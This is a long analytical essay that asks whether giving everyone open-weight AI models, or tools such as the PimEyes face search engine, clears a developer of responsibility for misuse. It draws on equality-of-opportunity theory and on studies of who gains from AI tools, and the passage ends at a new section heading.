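# Does Giving Everyone the Same Capability Discharge a Developer's Moral Responsibility?

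## The claim that equal access clears the developer

The developer of a powerful piece of software must decide who can use it. The developer can keep the software on its own computers and sell access, or publish it for anyone to copy. Security researchers have long published programs that break into computer systems, partly so that owners can test their own systems. A few companies have opened face search engines to any paying customer. Several AI companies now publish the kind of model that their rivals make available only to users who log in.

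With AI models, this kind of publication is called open-weight release. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces, so anyone who has the weights has the model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, though some need specialized hardware while others run on a personal device. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead sell access to closed models through websites and programming interfaces, which lets them monitor use and shut out people who misuse the product, as TIME explained in July 2024. A developer that has released weights cannot monitor or cut off use of the copies people run themselves, and it cannot recall those copies.

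The stakes have grown as models have become more capable. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. US policy has so far leaned towards leaving open-weight models alone. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that a voluntary federal review of advanced models would exempt open ones. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, was still pressing for access in December, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

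When somebody uses a published tool to do harm, its developer often argues that everyone got the same tool, that no one has an unfair advantage, and that what people do with it is their own affair. This is the level-playing-field defense, the claim that a developer who gives everyone the same capability is not responsible for the harm some people do with it.

### What the developer would be cleared of

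To discharge a responsibility is to satisfy it or end it, so that the person owes nothing further and deserves no blame. Those two results are separate. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for harm already done, and forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair harm. If a water main bursts for reasons no engineer could have foreseen, the water company may deserve no blame for the flood, but it still has to shut the valve and mend the pipe. A developer could likewise be blameless for a misuse it could not have anticipated and still owe the public a warning or a fix. A developer that releases open weights cannot withdraw the copies, so it has to do most of what it can to prevent harm before publishing them.

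On the question of blame, "everyone got the same tool" can mean at least three things. It may be a justification, a claim that releasing the tool was right even after counting the harm. Whether that is true depends on what the release did for everyone, or on what people have a right to. If the claim holds, the developer has done no wrong but may still owe something for the harm. In a stock example from moral philosophy, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin to stay alive. The hiker acts rightly but should still pay for the broken door.

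The claim may instead be an excuse, which concedes that the release was a mistake but denies that the developer deserves blame for it. The usual grounds are that the developer could not reasonably have known this or had no tolerable alternative. The evidence for an excuse concerns the developer's situation at the time, which can change between releases. For example, a company that has watched people misuse one version of a tool cannot claim the same ignorance about the next.

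The developer may instead accept that something blameworthy happened but claim that the blame transfers to the person who used the tool. Two people can both be to blame for one harm, so the developer must explain why the user's guilt leaves the developer with none.

A developer can offer all three as alternative defenses, as defendants in court do, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Proof that a model saved hospitals money helps to justify its release but has no bearing on whether a burglar who used it is solely to blame for the burglary. Much of the slogan's persuasive force comes from shifting from one defense to another.

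### Statements by its advocates, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founding case included wide distribution as a safety measure. On December 11, 2015, its founders announced that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) carried the same wording the next day. Alexander (2015) attacked the plan a few days later in *Should AI Be Open?*, but ended the quotation at "possible". The omission matters because, with "safely" included, the founders promised to spread AI only as far as safety allowed, so the developer still has to judge every release.

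Alexander, a blogger, also quoted an interview that OpenAI's founding co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, gave to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether open publication would not also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that good people contain bad ones by outnumbering them, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single overwhelmingly powerful AI with nothing to counteract it. This is an early form of the parity version of the defense, in which people of roughly equal power hold one another in check. Altman's variant also assumes that well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones and that their efforts add up.

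Alexander thought both men were worried about the wrong danger. He imagined a careful team that works out how to build a very powerful AI and publishes its findings while it continues testing. A careless rival downloads the work and switches the AI on. Under open publication, he argued, the most careless developer in the world decides how soon such an AI is switched on. He granted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. His objection is narrow but sound, because equal power can deter someone who weighs the consequences of an attack but does nothing to prevent an accident.

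OpenAI's leaders accepted this point earlier than the public knew. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, emailed Alexander's post to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied in an internal email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduced from court records. Sutskever accepted that open publication could help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI, so he thought it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer. For the time being, he considered sharing everything the right strategy because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) later published the exchange to show that its mission had never implied open-sourcing artificial general intelligence. Within a month of the announcement, then, the founders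 were treating open science as temporary and the "Open" in the name as a promise about who would share the benefits.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the next influential statement in July 2024, when Meta released a new generation of its Llama models. He called the models open source, though critics told TIME that their licence restricts use in ways that true open source does not. Zuckerberg distinguished unintended harm, which he expected outside scrutiny to reduce, from deliberate misuse. On misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors who have less.

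That sounds like parity, and it is close to the opposite. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that a person's power to attack or defend is the quality *m* of their model multiplied by the computing power *c* they can run it on. Open release makes *m* the same for everyone. A defender's power relative to an attacker's is then

(*m* × *c*<sub>defender</sub>) / (*m* × *c*<sub>attacker</sub>) = *c*<sub>defender</sub> / *c*<sub>attacker</sub>

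and the model drops out. An institution with a thousand times the attacker's computing power keeps a thousandfold advantage. If computing power were level too, the ratio would be one and the check that Zuckerberg described would vanish. His 2024 argument depends on the field not being level. A developer who relies on it cannot add that no one has an unfair advantage, since the safety of the arrangement consists in some people having a very large one. What the developer can say is that the right people have it. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, disputed exactly this when he told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would turn models like Llama to their own purposes. Sutskever's worry in 2016 had been the same inequality of hardware, with the unscrupulous party on the winning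 side of it.

The parity version of the claim returned in an open letter of July 24, 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came near American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, prompted the letter while the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of them on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and answer attacks. They do not promise that defenders will have any advantage over attackers.

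Early reports about who had not signed the letter are out of date. The first copy had 25 names, and Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) correctly reported that day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among 32 signatories, and by July 27 Axios also listed Google. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 270 names, including Amazon's but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open weights but rejected the claim that they favor defenders.

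Zuckerberg returned to the subject on August 10, 2026 in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, and this time he used both versions of the argument. Much of the essay argues from parity. He wrote that one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, all systems would become more secure. He reasoned the same way about businesses and lawyers. On terrorism and cybercrime, he argued instead that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". He wrote that society ensures this, and that with AI, defenders will have more computing power and sometimes more advanced models. He proposed that laboratories give the government engineers and unfinished versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems early. Ordinary users would get free versions and could bid at auction for more computing power.

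The two halves can be reconciled. Most countries treat physical force this way, with citizens equal to one another and the police stronger than any of them, and Zuckerberg draws that comparison himself. But in that arrangement, stronger institutions keep people safe, rather than equal access. Whether a release is defensible then depends on whether those institutions are in fact ahead and whose interests they serve.

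### Why people find it persuasive

All these statements express a reasonable fear of concentrated power. If only one company holds a decisive capability, everyone else has to trust that company and any government that can pressure it. The 2026 letter also warns of single points of failure, because outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails and thieves can steal it. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that most technology companies are far from secure enough to keep China from taking their models. If he is right, withholding models leaves a few large companies and a hostile state with the capability, and universities and small firms without it. In his 2026 essay he went further and said the most dangerous scenario is one in which laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

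A second attraction is that equal access gives users freedom. An organization that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data there, adapt the model to its work, and keep using it if a supplier raises prices or changes its terms. It is also not bound by the supplier's opinions. Zuckerberg gives the example of a leading model that would not help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents, on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Few people would want a word processor that behaved like that, and a developer who refuses to police users can fairly call this respect for them.

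Open weights also make scrutiny easier. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model, find its flaws and build safeguards without asking permission, whereas outsiders studying a closed model see only what the company lets them see. The 2026 signatories cite the record of open-source software, much of which runs the internet.

People on both sides of this debate have interests in the outcome. TIME noted that an open ecosystem built around Meta's models would free Meta from the kind of control Apple has over it on the iPhone. Critics of Anthropic, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its closed products. Neither observation shows that either side's arguments are wrong. The more important limit is that all three attractions can help justify a release, but they don't establish who answers for a particular harm.

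### PimEyes, the defense in one interview

OpenAI, Meta and the signatories of the letter argue for release and mostly don't discuss blame. Giorgi Gobronidze had to address it in 2022, when the German news site netzpolitik.org questioned him about stalkers. Gobronidze, a security scholar from Georgia, had recently bought PimEyes, a search engine that takes a photograph of a face and returns web pages showing the same face or similar ones. In the interview, titled *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, he lays out every step of the level-playing-field defense and makes the concessions that make it hard to maintain.

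The interviewers pointed out that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM could all have built such an engine but had not opened one to the public. Gobronidze replied that a technology is more likely to become dangerous when only a narrow group holds it, so making it public was right. When they asked whether it would always help stalkers more than their victims, he conceded that the offensive side might be stronger in theory. In practice, he said, most of his customers were women, and the company had got more than 10,000 images taken down, 90% of them revenge porn. He said no crimes had been committed with PimEyes, reasoning that the company would give the police any information they asked for.

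The takedowns are a real benefit. The count of crimes is much weaker evidence, because people usually never learn that a stranger has looked up their face. Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* described one user who unmasked people harassing him on Twitter and another who looked for explicit photographs of his Facebook friends. The second man's friends had nothing to take to the police. Some uses are also hard to classify as attack or defense. US senator Blackburn (2025) wrote to Gobronidze after activists used PimEyes to help identify at least 20 immigration officers. Blackburn saw a threat to the officers' safety, but someone worried about concentrated power might see citizens keeping watch on the state.

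Gobronidze covered the remaining steps briefly. He said stalkers would stalk with or without PimEyes, and copies would remain if the company closed. He blamed the person who misuses the search engine, not the company, and compared the company to a gunmaker. He also said that users share responsibility and that the photographs were already on other people's websites. Yet in the same answer he said of minimizing the risks, "this is our responsibility".

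Gobronidze had acted on that, too. PimEyes charged a monthly fee, up to about 370 euros for unlimited searches, and had recently banned 25 subscribers on the unlimited plan for suspicious activity. Staff looked for accounts that uploaded pictures of many different women or of children. Gobronidze said he ran the engine at 40 percent of its technical capacity, down from 60. He had blocked Russia so that it could not search for Ukrainian soldiers, and Iran so that it could not hunt dissidents. Large gaps remained. For example, the company did not check whether a customer had permission to search for a friend's face. Still, nearly everything he did to make PimEyes safer made access to it less equal. If he had believed that publishing to everyone ended his responsibility, he would have had no reason to do any of this. He seems to have denied backward-looking responsibility for what stalkers do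 but accepted a forward-looking duty to get in their way.

### The argument step by step

Put together from these statements, the full defense has six premises and a conclusion:

1. **Equal access.** The developer makes the same capability available to everyone.
2. **Equal power.** People with the same access have the same power, so no one gains an unfair advantage over anyone else.
3. **Cancellation.** Where power is equal, defensive uses offset harmful ones, and the release does not make people less safe overall.
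4. **Substitutes.** Those who do harm would have got an adequate version of the capability anyway, from a rival, by theft or by building it.
5. **User choice.** Each person who does harm with the capability chooses to do so and answers for it.
6. **Small shares.** Any responsibility left over is divided among so many contributors that the developer's part is negligible.

Conclusion: the developer is not responsible for the harm. It deserves no blame and owes nothing further.

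Hardly anyone asserts the whole argument. Altman, Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories argue for something like the first four premises. In 2026 Zuckerberg also wanted Meta's independent directors to approve the safety criteria for each release, which suggests that the company does not think it has no responsibility. But a developer needs the complete argument to be cleared altogether.

The first three premises form a chain of reasoning that leads to a justification, which fails if any step fails. Premise 4 is independent of them and can support either a justification (the release added little harm) or an excuse (holding back would have been futile). Premise 5 shifts responsibility away from the developer, and premise 6 is a fallback for any responsibility the others fail to remove. Showing that attack and defense do not cancel therefore does not defeat the developer's argument, because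 the developer can still rely on premise 4 or 5.

This retreat creates a conflict between premise 3, that the release armed defenders, and premise 4, that it did not change much. If attackers could already download a rival's model, so could defenders, and the developer can no longer claim the benefit while disowning the harm. The developer could reply that perhaps criminals can get substitutes through theft or black markets that law-abiding people cannot. Gobronidze seems to have believed something similar, since he thought stalkers would manage without PimEyes while the women who used it to find leaked images needed it. That may be true of some tools, but it is a factual claim that the developer has to prove case by case.

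The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. Premises 4, 5 and 6 concern blame for past or future harm. They do not address the duties to warn, to test before release, or to help with repairs, some of which only the developer may be able to carry out. Premise 3 might remove these duties if cancellation were complete, because there would be no added harm to prevent. But cancellation requires premise 2, which does not follow from premise 1, because people with equal access to what the developer publishes can still differ in power, depending on what they already have.

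## Why the same tool gives people unequal power

The level-playing-field defense rests on the assumption that equal access gives people equal power, which hardly anyone would accept for most tools. Anyone can read the tax code, yet accountants get more out of it than their clients do. The assumption is more plausible for AI, because a model can supply some of the skill its user lacks. Researchers have run several experiments on who gains when people of different ability get the same AI tool, and the results are mixed.

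### An open contest that the same families win

In "The Idea of Equality" (1962), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors. Warriors must be very strong, and in the past they all came from a few wealthy families. Reformers change the rules so that anyone can take a test of strength. The wealthy families still supply almost all the warriors, because everyone else is too badly fed to pass. When the reformers complain, the wealthy answer that people fail the test because they are weak, whatever their income, and that the poor have simply had bad luck.

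Williams thought this a poor answer, because everyone in the story knows why the poor are weak and society could do something about it. His objection applies only to disadvantages that somebody could remove. A developer that says anyone can download its model, knowing that most people can't run it or judge its output, is making the wealthy families' argument, at least where it could easily help those people.

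The comparison is imperfect because copies of software, unlike places in the warrior class, are not limited, so a release can leave every user better off than before. But power over other people is relative. If a tool doubles one firm's output and raises its competitor's by a tenth, the competitor produces more than before but is weaker relative to the first firm.

Philosophers call what the reformers achieved formal equality of opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes it as a family of views on which it is enough that a position is open to all, even if people's backgrounds largely decide who gets it. The entry also explains the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between opportunity and access. Everyone may have the opportunity to become a professional athlete because no rule forbids it, but people who aren't physically capable of it lack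 access. What developers call equal access is only equal opportunity in Cohen's terms, and a release does not by itself produce equal access in his sense.

In economics, a "level playing field" requires much more than identical treatment. In *Equality of opportunity*, the economist John Roemer (2002) explained how well a person fares by their circumstances, their effort and policy. Circumstances are the things a person can't control, or for which society chooses not to hold them responsible. The field is level when policy has compensated for bad circumstances so that, as far as possible, only effort affects how well people fare.

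Circumstances also affect how hard people try, so Roemer measures effort by a person's rank among people in the same circumstances, whom he calls a type. Suppose effort in an advantaged type is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and in a disadvantaged type from 0.25 to 1.25. Someone who scores 1.25 has outdone everyone else in the disadvantaged type. In the advantaged type, the same score beats only a quarter of the others. If *v*<sub>t</sub>(π, φ) is the outcome for people of type *t* at effort rank π under policy φ, then the equal-opportunity policy is the φ that maximizes

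∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> min<sub>t</sub> *v*<sub>t</sub>(π, φ) dπ

At each level of effort, one type does worst. The best policy is the one with the highest sum of these worst results across all levels.

A policy that levels the playing field usually gives people different amounts of resources. In a mid-1990s essay for Boston Review, Roemer gave the example of a parent who spends more on the education of a child who learns slowly. By this standard, giving everyone the same model levels the field only if everyone was already equally well placed. Otherwise, leveling it would mean giving extra computing power and training to the people who have least.

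A developer can fairly reply that this is a government's job. Roemer's theory concerns social policy, and nothing in it shows that a software company owes its users equal prospects. But a developer that gives this reply can no longer claim that its users have equal power, only that it didn't create the inequalities they brought with them.

A developer might add that skilled users earned their advantage, since Roemer lets people keep what their effort brings. That is reasonable when two firms bid for the same contract. But someone whose bank account is emptied by a skilled user was not competing with the thief, and is no better off because the thief worked hard to learn the skill.

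### Turning access into results

These arguments all distinguish having a tool from getting something out of it. Conversion capacity is a person's or group's ability to turn access to a tool into results. The term adapts an idea of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who objected to measuring how well people live by what they own. A bicycle gives someone transport only if they can ride it, the roads are passable, and local custom lets them ride.

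The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions that determine whether people can turn resources into things they actually do. For an AI model, personal factors include skill and language, social factors include having a job in which the output is useful, and environmental factors include reliable electricity and a fast computer. Sen shows how many separate ways equal access can fail. A highly skilled programmer without suitable hardware is stuck, and so is a company that has plenty of servers but nobody who knows what to ask.

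In a 1990 paper on how companies innovate, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described a firm's "absorptive capacity", its ability to recognize valuable outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on related knowledge the firm already has. A firm's own research therefore produces discoveries and also makes the firm better at using other people's. A firm that invests in this ability too late may not recognize what it is missing. If the same holds for AI, organizations that learned to use last year's open model start with an advantage in using this year's, and their lead can grow with each release even though everyone gets the same models.

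The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, concluded more broadly from development projects that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people already have. In one of his thought experiments, a well-connected professional and a poor farmer each try to raise money for charity using only email. Their email accounts are identical, but the professional raises far more because of their contacts. Toyama also accounts for motives. A tool that amplifies intentions will make a well-run clinic more helpful and a gang of fraudsters more harmful, even if both are equally skilled.

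A simple formula captures most of this:

gain = access × conversion capacity, or *G* = *A* × *k*

*A* is what the tool offers, and is zero for anyone who doesn't have it. The conversion capacity *k* is specific to a person, a tool and a task. Because the two are multiplied, skilled people gain nothing from a tool they don't have, which is the best argument for releasing it, and neither do people who have the tool but can't use it.

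How much power people have afterwards depends also on where they started. Write *b* for a person's power before the release, and compare a leader (1) with someone who is behind (2). After both get the tool, the gap between them is

(*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>) + *A*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>)

If the person who starts ahead is also better at using the tool, as Toyama would expect, the gap grows, and a more capable tool makes it grow more. The gap shrinks only if the person who starts behind gains more from the tool. Equal access would produce equal power only if that extra gain happened to match the original gap exactly.

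### Two users with one model

An example with invented figures shows how the parts interact. A security consultant and a student download the same open-weight model to look for flaws in a program that both have permission to test. Each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a real flaw, but the model also raises many false alarms. The consultant has a server that can run 1,000 attempts a day, and can tell half of the real flaws from the false alarms. The student has a laptop that can run 20 attempts a day, and can recognize one real flaw in ten.

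- Consultant: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 flaws a day
- Student: 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 flaws a day, or one every 50 days

The model contributes the same 0.01 to each line. The consultant finds 250 times as many flaws as the student because the consultant has fifty times the computing power and five times the skill. If the developer releases a model that is twice as good at finding flaws, the consultant finds 10 a day and the student 0.04, which doubles the difference between them and leaves the ratio unchanged.

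Now suppose that the new model finds flaws no more often than the original but checks its own work and discards the false alarms, so neither user has to recognize which flaws are real. The consultant now finds 10 flaws a day, twice as many as before, and the student finds 0.2, ten times as many. The ratio between them drops from 250 to 50, and all of the remaining gap comes from hardware. Renting a server would close that gap too, but only for as long as the student could pay for it.

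In absolute terms, the difference between the two has grown from about 5 flaws a day to almost 10. That daily total matters to someone who has to find every flaw, as defenders often do. Attackers often need only one, and for that purpose the important change is that a student who once waited 50 days to find a flaw now waits five.

### Where weaker users gained most

The best-known experiment on AI at work found the opposite of what Toyama's claim predicts. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small US businesses' technical questions by chat. Their employer introduced an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents got it at different times, mostly between late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare those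 who had it with those still waiting. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%.

Almost none of that gain went to the best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings, and found that productivity rose by 36% in the bottom fifth but did not change significantly in the top fifth, whose work fell slightly in quality. New staff also learned faster, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but a pilot with about 25 randomly chosen agents produced similar results.

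The design of the tool explains much of this. The AI company that supplied it to the employer trained the model on customer-support chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The scarce skill in that job was knowing what a good agent would say next, and the assistant suggested this to everyone. Top agents gained little from suggestions that matched their own habits. Weaker agents seem to have retained some of the skill. During outages, agents who had used the tool for a few months still worked faster than they had before they got it, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

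This is evidence for releasing AI tools widely, and other studies support it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experiments on business writing, law exams, programming and consulting in which AI also helped weaker performers most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Chats became shorter and customers gave better ratings, but the tool disrupted the way the best agents worked. It also didn't reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, which suggests the service improved more than the solutions did.

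Even so, the weaker agents did not become equal to the stronger ones. The bottom fifth solved about half a problem more per hour, a 36% improvement, so they must have gone from roughly 1.4 an hour to 1.9. That is a little less than the average agent who received the tool had been solving before getting it. These agents also had far more in common than access. Unlike people who download a model at home, they all did the same kind of work, used a model the AI company had adapted to that work, and got a three-hour training session from the company.

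### Where the tool left the judgment to the user

Small business owners in Kenya got much less help with choosing what to do. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 of them, who ran anything from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. Half received an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and adjusted to give advice suited to Kenya. The other half received a standard business guide, which hardly anyone used. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups about revenue and profit.

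The adviser had no detectable effect on average, because the two halves of the sample went in opposite directions. Owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median improved by about 15%, while those below the median did about 8% worse than similar owners without the AI. In an early draft by Otis and colleagues, the evidence for the loss is fairly strong (*p* = 0.007), the evidence for the gain is weak (*p* = 0.07), and the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.013). The published journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that high performers "may have benefited".

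In that early draft, the researchers attributed the losses to weak performers asking about harder problems. They later dropped this explanation because the two groups turned out to ask similar questions and get similar answers. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they used. Struggling owners tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices and buying advertisements, which cost money and may not suit the business. Stronger owners found specific changes that suited theirs, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

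In the formula's terms, the struggling owners had a negative conversion capacity, meaning they would have been better off without the tool. The tool gave everyone both good and bad ideas, users had to choose between them, and weak performers lacked the skill to choose well. A support agent who tries a bad suggestion sees the customer's reaction within minutes, but an owner who cuts prices may not know for weeks whether it was a mistake.

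People can learn some of that skill. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in education that measured what the paper calls AI interaction competence, meaning how well people state what they want, interpret uncertain answers and refine them. Differences in this competence affected who benefited, but training and a structured way of approaching the task reduced the spread without lowering average results. Williams's condition therefore applies, because somebody could remove a disadvantage that a short course can reduce. The obvious step for a developer that wants to rely on equal power is to teach people to use the tool, but a public course would also teach people the developer would rather not help.

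### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI gives untrained people a dangerous ability. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, without protocols or instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI.

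The AI group had the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. It started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. It also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, when they were released.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended almost every session.

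These figures don't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. Overall, the results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit of uncertain size.

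The novices' difficulties fit the idea of conversion capacity. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner has little basis for noticing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what sterile technique looks like. Using the AI more did not help participants grow cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. The idea fits less well with the finding that, on the same task, people with more biology or AI experience did not benefit more than the rest. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist would have gained.

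Novices did far better when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology questions and coding problems. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The main exception was a set of long written answers on virology, where novices scored about the same with or without AI. On many of the tests, novices with AI came close to human experts or beat them.

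This contrast may arise because the model's answer is the finished product in a computer test, so a good model can supply most of what a novice lacks. In the laboratory, somebody still has to carry out the model's instructions by hand and correct what goes wrong. The same model can therefore narrow the gap between novices and experts in planning an experiment but leave a large gap in performing one.

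A developer can use the laboratory trial to argue that a release is safer than it looks, since most people who might want to make a virus could not do so with a chatbot's help. That is a legitimate point in favor of release, but it contradicts the claim of equal power, because the protection depends on people being unequally able to use the tool. It doesn't cover people who already have the training, and it may be temporary. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and their users will improve and other tools may automate laboratory work. Developers have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025.

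### Free to download, expensive to run

Skill is the part of conversion capacity that AI can most easily replace, as the self-checking model did for the student. Hardware is harder to replace, because a model cannot run on a computer that lacks the memory to hold it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates releasing a model from making it accessible. Access in this sense requires the resources to run the model, the technical ability to operate it, and a use for what it can do. Language alone can limit that use. Meta's Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages, including Spanish but not Swahili, so a Swahili speaker got less from the same weights than a Spanish speaker did.

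Solaiman and colleagues worked out what it took to run two leading open models of early 2025. Both need several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000, and its H200 has 141 gigabytes and cost about $32,000. The first three rows of the table give their figures, which cover only the chips and not servers, electricity or staff.

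| Use | Chips needed | Approximate cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, compressed to 8 bits per parameter | 8 H100s | $200,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, full precision and longest inputs | 12 H100s | $300,000 |
| DeepSeek v3, 8 bits per parameter | 8 H200s | $256,000 |
| A model with a trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 15 H100s | $375,000 |
| Retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B | 41 H100s | $1,025,000 |

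The last two rows follow from their other numbers. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and the largest open models now have about a trillion. At 8 bits each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Running a model takes roughly 20% more memory than storing it, so a model this size needs about 1,200 gigabytes, the memory of 15 H100s. Adjusting every parameter of Llama 3.1 takes 3,250 gigabytes, or 41 H100s. Cheaper methods adjust only a small part of a model, sometimes with worse results. Chip prices also change a lot, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

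Access to private copies of the biggest models is equal only in name, because most people who are allowed to download them have no machine that can load them. A large bank can easily afford the necessary chips, but a village school or a freelance journalist cannot.

But occasional users can avoid most of the hardware barrier, because companies host open models and charge by the token, a fragment of a word. In early 2025, a million tokens of output, enough for several novels, cost $1.10 with DeepSeek v3 and $16 with Llama 3.1. At those prices, someone with a phone and a few dollars could use a model that needs a quarter of a million dollars' worth of chips.

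Using a hosted copy also brings back the dependence that open weights were meant to end. The host can watch what customers do, change the model or close their accounts, just as the seller of a closed model can. This makes hosted copies less attractive to criminals, which is a point in favor of release, but also less attractive to dissidents with good reasons for secrecy.

Someone who wants privacy on a small budget can run a smaller model instead. Solaiman and colleagues note that an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model works on a personal computer. It performs well for its size, but the bank runs a larger one.

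## When universal access concentrated advantage and when it spread it

If a bank runs a larger model than a freelance journalist does, that alone does not harm the journalist. The difference starts to matter if the journalist investigates the bank and the bank sues. A release can therefore leave people with very unequal power and still greatly help the poorest. Any verdict on a past case of universal access depends on whether one looks at the inequality or at the benefit to the poorest.

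### Three tests of a release

The absolute test is whether the worst-off people are better off than they would have been without the release. The gap test is whether the gap between them and the best-off has shrunk. The power test is whether stronger people can now more easily take something from weaker people or make them accept worse terms.

The same release can raise everyone's income and widen the gap between them without giving anyone more power over others. Suppose a free translation tool raises a street trader's income by 10% and an exporter's by 30%. The trader has gained and the gap has grown, but the exporter has no more power over the trader than before, because the two never deal with each other. If they later bid for the lease on the same shop, however, the trader may lose it despite earning more than before.

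A developer can say that a release did good for everyone only if it passes the absolute test, and that nobody gained an unfair advantage only if it also passes the power test. The gap test matters less for blame because a gap can widen without anyone losing anything. Growing power over others is more serious, partly because it can hurt people who never used the tool.

### Goods that depend on having more than others

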